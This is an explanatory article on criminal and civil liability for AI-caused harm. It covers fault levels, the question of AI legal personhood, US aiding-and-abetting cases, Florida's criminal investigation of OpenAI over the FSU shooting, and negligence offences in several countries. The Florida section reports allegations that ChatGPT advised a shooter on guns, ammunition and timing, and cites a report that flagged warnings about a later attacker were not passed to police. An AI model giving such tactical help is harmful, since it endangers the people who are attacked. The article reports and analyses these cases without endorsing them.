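# Criminal and civil liability for AI harms across borders: intent, negligence and which country's law applies

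## What do fault and jurisdiction mean when an AI system causes harm?

Liability law determines who is legally responsible when an AI system kills or injures someone, damages property or costs people money. Very little of this law is specific to AI, so judges and prosecutors mostly rely on general rules on homicide, negligence and defective products. Many of these rules are older than computers, and courts and prosecutors have little experience applying them to AI. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker observed in 2026 that very few such cases had reached the courts, although businesses were deploying AI in almost every sector.

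AI services also routinely cross borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others, and those countries disagree about how blameworthy someone must be before the law punishes them or makes them pay damages. Who is liable for a death therefore depends on the level of fault the law requires and on which country's courts and law apply.

In an invented case, a company in California builds a medical chatbot, and a private clinic in Manchester, England, puts it on its website. A patient asks how to take methotrexate, which arthritis patients like him take once a week. The chatbot tells him to take the weekly dose every day. He does, and he dies. The company is the *developer*, which builds the model. The clinic is the *deployer*, which offers it in a service, and the patient is the *user*.

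### Criminal and civil liability

The same death can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. A prosecutor normally brings the criminal case on behalf of the state. The victim's family cannot call it off, and a conviction can mean a fine or prison. In the civil case, whoever suffered the harm, here the patient's widow, sues for damages and can settle whenever she likes.

A prosecutor has to prove more than a civil claimant does. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the standard of proof as beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case and on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, in a civil one. The difference matters a lot with AI because often nobody can explain why a model produced a particular answer. Suppose the developer skipped a safety test, and experts think it 70% likely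 that the test would have caught the methotrexate error. That evidence is enough for the widow to show in a civil case that the skipped test caused the death, but it doesn't meet the criminal standard.

The standard of proof is separate from the level of fault. To convict someone of causing death by careless driving in England, a prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, but the only fault required is carelessness.

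In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) argues that damages only move money between two parties and don't mark the conduct as wrong. A conviction publicly condemns the conduct, and can allow a court to order a model withdrawn or put the company on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe, who is arguing for a new crime, slightly overstates the contrast, since civil courts can also order a defendant to stop doing something, and American juries can award punitive damages. But no civil court can send anyone to prison for the patient's death or give the company a criminal record.

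### The levels of fault

Criminal lawyers call the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The clearest ranking of these mental states is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, issued in 1962. The Code is not itself law. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's drafters urged legislatures to replace words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously", with four defined terms. Some US states did so, including New Jersey, whose version, reproduced in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), follows the Code closely.

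The first four rows below give the Code's definitions for crimes that require a result, such as a death. The last two rows add the levels that matter mostly outside criminal law.

| Level | What the prosecutor or claimant must show | The developer of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result was the defendant's "conscious object" | An engineer with a grudge against the patient alters the model so that it gives him a lethal dose |
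| Knowledge | The defendant was aware that the result was "practically certain" | Tests show the lethal answer nearly every time anyone asks about methotrexate. The company wants nobody dead, and releases the chatbot anyway |
| Recklessness | The defendant consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | Tests show the lethal answer now and then. The product manager reads the report and launches without a fix, to keep the date |
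| Criminal negligence | The defendant should have been aware of such a risk, and failing to see it was a gross deviation from reasonable care | Nobody tested drug doses at all, and the danger never crossed anyone's mind |
| Civil negligence | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would, and this caused foreseeable harm | The company tested hundreds of drugs properly, but left methotrexate off the list through a clerical slip |
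| Strict liability | No fault. In a product case, the product was defective and caused the harm | The company tested methotrexate by the best methods available, and the model still got it wrong |

Under the Code's homicide provisions, which Open Casebook reproduces, killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is negligent homicide. Proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies any lower one. If a statute names no level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so a legislature that wants to punish negligence has to write it into the offence.

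A reckless manager was aware of the risk, while a criminally negligent one was not but should have been. This distinction is a problem for AI because a company that tests thoroughly creates evidence of its own awareness, while a company that never tests leaves less evidence. The law partly addresses this. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists is treated as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for US practitioners, adds that prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness, where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the truth. Deciding to release a medical product with no testing may itself be a conscious disregard of risk.

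When a product has millions of users, its maker can be almost certain that it will kill someone, even if the risk to each user is tiny. Suppose the chatbot gives one fatal answer in every million conversations and holds ten million conversations a year. The company should expect about ten deaths a year, and the chance of a year without any is roughly 1 in 22,000. Read literally, the Code's definition of knowledge is satisfied, which would make releasing the chatbot murder. A court assessing recklessness can consider whether the benefits justified the risk, but the definition of knowledge has no such step. Makers of cars and medicines are in the same position. A court would be unlikely to adopt the literal reading, although the wording allows it.

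Criminal and civil negligence differ in degree. Ordinary carelessness is enough for damages, but most common-law countries punish only a gross departure from reasonable care. Some civil-law countries also punish less serious carelessness. (*Common-law* countries, such as England, the United States and Canada, have law that grew largely out of judges' decisions, while *civil-law* countries, such as Germany and the Netherlands, base theirs on comprehensive codes. "Civil-law" here refers to the type of legal system, not to civil liability, which both kinds of country have.)

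Strict liability is mainly a civil law concept. The Code allows it for "violations", its lowest class of offence, and for crimes in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties.

Lawyers in continental Europe divide the middle levels of fault differently. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, describes intention as a combination of knowledge and will. Its weakest form is *conditional intent*, or dolus eventualis, in which the defendant foresees the harm as possible and accepts it. Someone who foresees the same harm without accepting it is only negligent, as is someone who failed to foresee it but could have. The manager who read the test report killed with conditional intent if she accepted that a few patients might die, but she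 was negligent if she sincerely trusted the clinic's staff to catch a bad dose. An American court could call her reckless in both cases.

### Why the chatbot is not the defendant

Nobody can prosecute or sue a chatbot that gives fatal advice, because only a legal person can be a defendant. Under the Model Penal Code, "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and other associations. The Law Commission likewise considers that AI systems have no legal personality in English law, so any liability has to fall on someone else.

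Legislatures could give AI systems the legal personality they now lack. Companies already have it, and the Law Commission points out that a river in New Zealand and temples in India have a form of it. The Commission lists the argument that an AI with legal personality could be held liable when no human is at fault. It also lists the arguments that such an AI could become a "liability shield" for its developer and would need its own money to pay a judgment. For criminal law, Sachoulidou raises the more basic objection that blame presupposes judgement and free will. A system without self-awareness or purposes of its own has neither, so punishing it would achieve none of the aims of punishment.

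Several US states have explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted such laws between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act, recorded by the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, that excludes artificial intelligence from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. One worry behind such bills is that companies will shift the blame for accidents onto their software. Air Canada tried something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case described by Just Security. After its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

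An employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In a summary of a July 2026 statement of English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, Whittaker explains that this rule does not extend to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person whose wrongs the employer could be liable for. The employer can still be liable if an employee misuses the AI.

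So lawyers have to look for fault in the people and companies around the system, based on what they knew or should have known. These parties may have different degrees of fault. If the developer left methotrexate off a test list by mistake, it was careless. If the clinic then received three complaints about wrong doses and kept the chatbot running, it may have been reckless. Real supply chains are longer than this one. The Law Commission's medical example includes the developer of a general-purpose model, a contractor that adapts it for diagnosis, a specialist that prepares the data, a software firm and the healthcare provider. The Commission thinks the provider probably owes patients a duty of care, but it finds the duties of everyone further up the chain unclear.

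Sometimes no one will be liable. Monash Lens' *The rise of the 'machine defendant'* describes how a designer might defend a criminal charge by arguing that any fault was the designer's but the physical act was the machine's, so no single defendant had both. Sachoulidou would accept some gaps of this kind. Where nobody could have foreseen what a system would do, convicting the nearest human just to avoid impunity would punish a person without guilt. The Law Commission says that plenty of harm already goes without a liable party, and that the question is whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory given what liability is for.

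### What a state can do, and whose law applies

"Jurisdiction" is a confusing word because it covers three different powers. A handbook for judges from ASIL, the American Society of International Law, takes the division from the Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential private summary of US law on the subject:

- Jurisdiction to *prescribe* is the power to make law for people or conduct. The British Parliament could pass a statute on medical chatbots that covers foreign companies whose products reach patients in Britain.
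- Jurisdiction to *adjudicate* is the power to put someone through the courts. An English court might hear a case against the Californian developer over the death in Manchester.
- Jurisdiction to *enforce* is the power to compel obedience or punish disobedience. English police cannot arrest an executive in San Francisco, and an English court officer cannot empty a bank account there, unless the American authorities help.

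A state can have the first power, or the first two, without the third. This is likely to be common for AI, since many countries use models whose developers keep their staff, servers and money elsewhere.

A criminal court applies its own state's criminal law, so if England tries the developer, it does so for an English crime. A civil court can apply another country's law. The widow might sue in California, because the company and its assets are there. The Californian judge could accept the case and still decide that English law governs the claim, because the patient took the drug and died in England. Lawyers call the law that governs the claim the *applicable law*. It determines matters such as whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care and which losses the widow can recover. The choice of court affects more practical matters, including whether a jury sits and how many of the developer's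 internal documents her lawyers can demand.

### A contrast that needs testing

It is often said that the United States punishes only intent while other countries also punish negligence, and this is partly true. According to Just Security, US prosecutors must in most cases show that a defendant acted knowingly or wilfully. Law & More's *AI and criminal law* predicts that Dutch prosecutions over AI-driven vehicles and medical devices will rest on the offence of causing death by negligence, which carries up to two years in prison.

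Both common-law and civil-law countries criminalise some negligence. The American Model Penal Code includes negligent homicide, and Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, argues that American states could already prosecute AI companies under existing law. England punishes manslaughter by gross negligence. Canada has negligence offences for organisations, which CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, says require a "marked departure" from the standard of care by the senior officer responsible. The terms also differ between countries, and Dutch and German lawyers classify as negligence some conduct that an American prosecutor would charge as recklessness.

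Even where negligence is a crime, a conviction is not guaranteed. Sachoulidou expects negligence offences to cover most criminal cases involving AI, but warns that the prosecutor must show that this particular defendant could have foreseen the harm, which is hard when the system's behaviour surprised the people who built it. The contrast between Germany and the United States, so far as it holds, concerns death and injury. Almost everywhere, breaking into a computer is a crime only if it is intentional, so a company whose carelessness lets its AI agents get into someone else's servers may have committed no intrusion offence in either country.

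## What must a US prosecutor prove against an AI company?

Most American criminal law is state law, so a death that a chatbot helped to cause would usually be a matter for the state where it happened. Federal prosecutors enforce the statutes Congress passes on subjects such as fraud, drugs, pollution and threats sent across state lines. Federal law comes closer than state law to punishing only intent, because federal judges presume that Congress wanted to punish only people with a guilty mind, even when a statute doesn't mention one.

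### The presumption of a guilty mind

In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough to convict someone under the federal threats statute, which names no state of mind. Anthony Elonis had posted verses on Facebook about killing his estranged wife, attacking a kindergarten class and killing an FBI agent who had visited him. He said they were rap lyrics. The trial judge told the jury to convict if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. The Court reversed the conviction because this was a negligence standard, and repeated an older maxim that "wrongdoing must be conscious to be criminal". It would be enough if Elonis wrote the posts in order to threaten, or knew that readers would see them as threats. An appeals court later upheld the conviction on the ground that any jury would have found that he knew.

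*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors serving sentences of more than 20 years for prescribing opioids. The federal drug statute makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" dispense a controlled drug "except as authorized", and doctors are authorised to prescribe for a legitimate medical purpose. Both men knew they were prescribing opioids but said they believed the prescriptions were proper. The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of authorisation, the prosecutor must prove that this particular doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised, or intended it to be. It rejected the government's argument that a doctor's belief should count only if it was objectively reasonable. Someone who claims an absurd belief can still be convicted, since the jury may not accept that the doctor really held it.

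In *Elonis*, the Court read a mental-state requirement into a statute that had none. In *Ruan*, the statute already had one, and the Court extended it to what separates the crime from ordinary medical practice. Suppose Congress made it a crime to knowingly release a medical chatbot "except after adequate testing". A developer that left methotrexate off its test list through a clerical error would know that it was releasing a chatbot. After *Ruan*, a court would probably also require proof that the developer knew the testing was inadequate. If so, the error would not be a crime.

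Both decisions interpret statutes and set no constitutional rule, so Congress can still punish carelessness if it does so clearly. They also leave unsettled whether recklessness is enough, which is the most important question for AI companies because a developer that reads a worrying test report and launches anyway is more likely to be reckless than to intend a death. In *Elonis*, the Court declined to decide whether recklessness would satisfy the threats statute.

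### Helping with someone else's crime

Often the user commits the crime, and the prosecutor has to show that the company helped. Federal law punishes anyone who aids or abets a crime as though they had committed it, and states have similar rules.

Justus Rosemond took part in a marijuana deal. A buyer ran off with the drugs, and someone on the sellers' side fired at him. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond hadn't fired, he had aided the separate crime of using a gun in a drug deal. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that helping with the drug deal was enough of an act to count as aiding the gun crime. But the jury also had to find that he learned of a companion's gun early enough to back out. Just Security summarizes the Court's two requirements as an act that advances the crime and an intention to help bring it about.

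General knowledge of misuse is therefore usually not enough. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be sure that some of them are planning violent crimes without knowing who will attack whom or having a particular crime to withdraw from. In a footnote in *Rosemond*, the Court took no view on a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how he will use the gun. A company whose staff read a user's plan and left the account active would be close to that case.

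Just Security compares two federal prosecutions to show when providing a service to criminals becomes a crime. Employees of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to hide what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. FedEx carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the statutes were different and the government never explained why it dropped the FedEx case. It suggests that prosecutors should look for detailed help, help that is useful mainly to criminals, and a business built around serving criminals.

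The Supreme Court took a similar approach in the civil case *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Antiterrorism Act, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms and that recommendation algorithms spread its material. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The platforms had treated the group like any other user and mostly failed to stop it. In 2025 the Court used similar reasoning to reject Mexico's civil suit against American gun makers. If passive indifference is not enough for civil liability, it is unlikely to support a conviction. But neither decision dealt with chatbots, and a chatbot that composes an answer to a would-be killer's question does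 more than a platform that carries someone else's post.

Federal prosecutors have shown little interest in testing the point. Just Security describes an August 2025 speech about digital assets in which the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division said that developers of "neutral tools" generally shouldn't be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. This is a statement of policy that doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a later administration can change it.

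### American crimes of carelessness

Congress and the states have also passed many laws that punish people who intended no harm.

| Offence | Fault required | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Federal involuntary manslaughter | Gross negligence, as courts generally read it | 8 years |
| Criminally negligent homicide in New York | Criminal negligence, defined much as in the Model Penal Code | 4 years |
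| Federal ship officers' manslaughter | Negligence; courts disagree on whether it must be gross | 10 years |
| Negligent violation of the Clean Water Act | Ordinary negligence, according to federal appeals courts | 1 year |
| Selling adulterated or misbranded food, drugs or medical devices | None, for a manager with the power to prevent it | 1 year |

The federal involuntary manslaughter law applies only in places under federal authority, such as military bases and American ships at sea. Elsewhere, state law governs careless killing, and large companies can be convicted under it. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started.

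Congress passed the first version of the ship officers' statute in 1838, after a series of deadly steamboat accidents. It covers captains, engineers and pilots whose "misconduct, negligence, or inattention" causes a death. One federal appeals court has held that ordinary negligence is enough to convict. After 34 people died in a 2019 fire on the *Conception*, a Californian dive boat, the trial judge required proof of gross negligence, and the jury still convicted the captain. The statute is a precedent for punishing carelessness with a dangerous new technology, but if a corporation owns the ship, the executive in charge of its operation is guilty only if he "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the neglect.

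In 1994, Edward Hanousek was supervising a rock-quarrying project beside an Alaskan railway. While he was at home, a contractor's backhoe operator hit an unprotected pipeline and spilled oil into a river. A jury convicted Hanousek under the Clean Water Act of negligently discharging the oil. A federal appeals court upheld his six-month prison sentence and held that ordinary negligence was enough for a conviction.

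Food and drug law doesn't require prosecutors to prove even negligence. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged other manufacturers' drugs, and some of its shipments were adulterated or misbranded. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although no one had shown he knew anything was wrong. It reasoned that the public couldn't protect itself from bad drugs, while people in "responsible relation" to the danger could at least try to prevent it.

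*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, told him so, and found signs of them again months later. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court held that a manager is guilty if his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and he failed to do so. He has a defence if he was powerless to prevent it. Park was fined $250, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months each in prison under the same doctrine, over a salmonella outbreak.

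The responsible-officer doctrine could already apply to some AI executives, because the food and drug statute covers medical devices, including some software. The head of a company that sells an adulterated or misbranded diagnostic system in the United States could be guilty without knowing of the defect. Congress has passed no such statute for general-purpose chatbots. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, has its own intent requirements.

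### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida may become the first state to test how far ordinary criminal law applies to an AI developer. On 21 April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee that killed two people and wounded six on 17 April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, is charged with murder and attempted murder. *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026) reports that his trial will not start until June 2027.

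According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, Uthmeier says that Ikner asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus, and that the chatbot advised him. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) adds that Ikner asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims would attract media attention. Uthmeier thinks such questions should at least have triggered a warning to the police.

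The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, lists the records prosecutors have subpoenaed. They want OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten others or themselves, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also want a list of everyone working on ChatGPT and organisation charts for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for safety decisions. The list doesn't mention internal messages or safety-test results, which would be better evidence of what those people knew.

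OpenAI denies responsibility. It told NPR that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" based on information widely available online and didn't encourage anything illegal. It described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use every day. The company says it contacted the police about the suspect's account after the shooting and is cooperating.

Prosecutors have since added the killings of two University of South Florida doctoral students to the investigation because the suspect in that case also used ChatGPT. The investigation was still open in September, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, and Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI by early December 2026. The state is also pursuing a civil suit, in which it now wants to halt OpenAI's development work, according to Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier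 seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

### Did OpenAI aid the shooter?

Uthmeier's office bases its case on Florida's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Florida's standard jury instructions require an aider to have had a "conscious intent" that the crime be committed. ChatGPT's answers could count as the assistance, but that intent has to come from a human being, because a company generally becomes guilty through what its employees do and think. So Uthmeier's claim that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" doesn't help much against OpenAI, though it may be right.

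Nobody has produced evidence that an OpenAI employee knew about Ikner before the shooting, let alone wanted him to succeed. In a victim's civil suit, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The features that separated Backpage from FedEx also mostly help OpenAI, because ChatGPT answers everyone's questions and OpenAI didn't build its business around killers. The prosecution's best point is that the alleged answers were detailed.

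Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, compares OpenAI's position with *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He charged them the same as anyone else, and the court held that knowing about their crimes did not make him part of them. Sheppard, a defence lawyer, thinks AI developers would have much the same defence, however foreseeable the occasional tragedy was. But prostitution was a minor offence, and the court suggested that a supplier's knowledge alone might be enough to infer intent if the crime was serious, as murder is. If an employee had read Ikner's messages and understood them, *Lauria* would be less helpful to OpenAI than Sheppard suggests, although a Florida court wouldn't have to follow it.

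Prosecutors could also argue that OpenAI deliberately avoided finding out what dangerous users were doing. In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) expect that a case could depend on such wilful blindness or on conscious disregard of known dangers. Wilful blindness can stand in for knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the killings. Aiding and abetting is therefore a weak theory unless the subpoenas reveal evidence much worse than what is public.

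### Manslaughter by culpable negligence

Manslaughter looks more promising, because the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Florida's manslaughter statute covers killing through "culpable negligence", a felony punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The standard jury instructions describe this negligence as "gross and flagrant" and require that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the conduct was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. Under the "should have known" standard, a company can be guilty even if it never thought about the danger.

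Law professors Matthew Tokson and Brandon Garrett discuss the case in The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). According to the article, legal experts see negligence or recklessness as the most plausible charges, and these are often misdemeanours, a less serious class of crime. In Florida, injuring someone through culpable negligence is a misdemeanour, and that charge might fit the six people who survived. Prosecutors normally have two years to bring it, which gives them until April 2027.

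One difficulty is showing that OpenAI's conduct was bad enough. Tokson thinks a conviction would be difficult in practice without internal documents recognising the risks. The evidence was strong in *People v. Knoller*, a Californian case that Just Security describes. Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control, and after she had repeatedly been advised to muzzle them. She was charged with murder, which requires more than manslaughter does, but prosecutors would want evidence of similar warnings in a case against OpenAI.

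Evidence closer to this has emerged about a later attack, a February 2026 mass shooting in British Columbia. Michigan Public cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's systems flagged the alleged attacker's account and that staff considered telling the police, but the company decided against it. A prosecutor could use that decision in a case about the Canadian deaths, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in April 2025, ten months before the attack.

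If prosecutors accuse OpenAI of failing to call the police, they must first show that it had a legal duty to call them, since people aren't normally guilty for doing nothing. OpenAI denies in the civil suit that it had a duty to warn anyone. In WUFT's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026), Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar who expects a criminal case to be hard, raises the concern that a duty to report would require AI companies to monitor conversations and guess which users are dangerous. Prosecutors would do better to argue that OpenAI acted, by running a product that gave tactical advice to someone asking about school shootings.

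Causation is the weakest part of the case. The state must prove that OpenAI's negligence caused the deaths, even though another person deliberately fired the gun. If Ikner could have found the same information with a search engine, as OpenAI's statement implies, he might have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT. A careless defendant can sometimes be convicted even when someone else deliberately did the killing. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students at his school. But the Crumbleys had bought their son a gun, and on the morning of the shooting the school had shown them his violent drawing. They had warning signs about their son in particular, whereas OpenAI says it knew nothing about Ikner's plans.

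Uthmeier seems unsure that current law is enough. In September he proposed criminal penalties for companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime. His office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). The wording could matter a lot, because Florida's Supreme Court applies its own presumption that crimes require a guilty mind. In 2004 it read a knowledge requirement into a sex-offender registration law that had none. But in 2012 it upheld a drug law even though the legislature had expressly removed part of the law's knowledge requirement. Florida couldn't use a new law to punish OpenAI for the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

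## Which countries punish carelessness, and how careless must a person be?

Canada, England, Germany, France, Japan and Italy all punish people who kill through carelessness, but they differ on how careless a person must be. Canada and England punish only conduct far below the standard of a reasonable person. In Germany, Japan and Italy an ordinary mistake can be enough, while France applies different tests to companies and individuals.

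Suppose again that an employee of the chatbot's developer makes a clerical slip and leaves methotrexate off the list of drugs to test. The chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, and he dies. The slip could be a crime in some of these countries, but not under the American Model Penal Code, because it is not a gross deviation from reasonable care.

### Gross carelessness in Canada and England

Section 219 of Canada's Criminal Code defines criminal negligence as "wanton or reckless disregard for the lives or safety of other persons". Prosecutors must prove what the Supreme Court of Canada calls a "marked and substantial departure" from how a reasonable person would have acted in the same circumstances. Despite the word "reckless", they don't have to prove that the defendant thought about the danger. Causing death by criminal negligence carries up to life imprisonment under section 220, and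 causing bodily harm carries up to ten years under section 221.

The Court applied the test in 2019 to Mitra Javanmardi, a Quebec naturopath who had given an 84-year-old man an intravenous injection of nutrients. Bacteria had contaminated the solution, and he died. Quebec law didn't allow naturopaths to give injections, but the Court restored her acquittal because she had trained in the technique and taken proper precautions. An AI developer that broke a safety regulation would likewise not be criminally negligent for that reason alone.

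In Canada, failing to act counts as criminal negligence only if the law imposes a duty to act. Parliament created one such duty, in section 217.1 of the Criminal Code, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine killed 26 men. Anyone who directs how another person works must take reasonable steps to prevent bodily harm to that person "or any other person". A chatbot is not a person, so giving it instructions doesn't create the duty. But the section's wording could cover a manager who directs engineers testing a medical chatbot, because she is directing people's work and bad testing can injure a patient.

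CIPPIC's *When AI Kills* notes that Canadian courts have not settled how criminal liability applies to companies whose AI kills someone, and it draws on workplace death cases for guidance. The mining company Detour Gold pleaded guilty to criminal negligence after leaking cyanide killed an employee. Metron Construction also pleaded guilty to that charge after an overloaded platform collapsed at a building site, killing four men. A court sentenced the project manager, Vadim Kazenelson, to three and a half years in prison because he had let the men work at a great height without enough lifelines.

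A Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025 would have created an AI offence. According to CIPPIC, it covered anyone who made an AI system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that, if the harm then occurred. This requires more fault than criminal negligence, so the bill would have added little for deaths. It would have added more for substantial property damage, which section 219 doesn't cover.

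In England the main offence is gross negligence manslaughter, which judges developed and Parliament has never defined. It carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The leading case, *R v Adomako* (1994), concerned an anaesthetist who failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's oxygen supply had come loose during an eye operation. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld his conviction. The prosecution must prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, that he or she breached it and so caused the death, and that the breach was bad enough to deserve punishment as a crime.

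Later cases made the test harder to meet. A defendant is guilty only if a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death, not just of serious injury. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a seven-year-old boy's eyes properly and missed signs of fluid on the brain. He died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown her.

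*Rose* could protect developers that test too little. If nobody has looked for a fault in a general-purpose chatbot, the company can argue that no risk of death was obvious. The argument is weaker for a medical chatbot, because everyone who builds one knows that a wrong dose can kill. With either chatbot, a clerical slip is unlikely to count as gross negligence. If the victim survives, England has no general crime of injuring someone carelessly, only specific ones, mainly for drivers.

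### Ordinary carelessness in Germany and Japan

Section 15 of the German Criminal Code limits punishment to intentional conduct unless a statute expressly punishes negligence. Section 222 punishes negligent killing with up to five years in prison, and section 229 punishes negligent bodily injury with up to three. The defendant must have broken a duty of care and been personally able to foresee and avoid the harm. The breach doesn't have to be gross, though its seriousness affects the sentence. Prosecutors drop many minor cases, often in return for a payment.

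The employee who left out methotrexate could therefore be guilty of negligent homicide in Germany. She was working on medical software and could have foreseen that an untested drug might lead to a fatal answer. If the patient survived with kidney damage, she could be guilty of negligently injuring him.

Japan punishes careless work more severely than other carelessness. Under Article 211 of its Penal Code, anyone who causes death or injury by failing to take the care their work requires faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. Courts read "work" broadly to include any repeated activity that can endanger people, paid or not. Someone who carelessly causes a death outside such an activity normally faces only a fine, unless the negligence was gross.

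Japanese prosecutors have used article 211 against people who worked on a product and never met the victim. In 2002 a wheel came off a truck in Yokohama and killed a pedestrian. Two quality managers at the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Motors, knew the same part had failed before but had not pressed for a recall. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 2012. Managers at an AI company who kept a chatbot running after similar complaints would be in a comparable position.

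### France's two standards

Under article 121-3 of the French Penal Code, ordinary negligence is enough to convict someone who directly causes harm. Since 2000, prosecutors have had to prove more against an individual who only helped create the dangerous situation or failed to prevent the harm. They must show that the person either deliberately broke a specific safety duty set by law or regulation, or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave danger the person could not have been unaware of. Mayors had lobbied for the change because courts were convicting them over accidents in their towns.

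Companies do not have this protection. A company can be guilty through ordinary negligence even if it caused the death indirectly, provided that the negligent person had legal authority to act for it. Article 221-6 punishes careless killing with up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000, or five years and €75,000 if the defendant deliberately broke a specific safety duty. The maximum fine for a company is five times as high.

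Almost everyone who builds a chatbot can cause a death only indirectly, because a patient still has to read the answer and take pills. In France, an employee whose slip led to such a death would probably be innocent, but her employer might be guilty. An executive who ignored repeated reports of fatal answers could be personally guilty.

### Italy's new AI offence

Italy already punishes careless killing with six months to five years in prison under article 589 of its Criminal Code. Ordinary negligence is enough, and the Code defines it to include carelessness, lack of skill, and breaking laws or regulations. A developer can therefore be negligent simply by breaking a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that follows.

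In September 2025 Italy's parliament passed Law 132, the country's general law on AI. Article 24 required the government to write offences, intentional or negligent, for failing to adopt AI safety measures. The deadline was 10 October 2026, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a regulatory tracker. The government met the deadline with Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, which came into force on 30 September.

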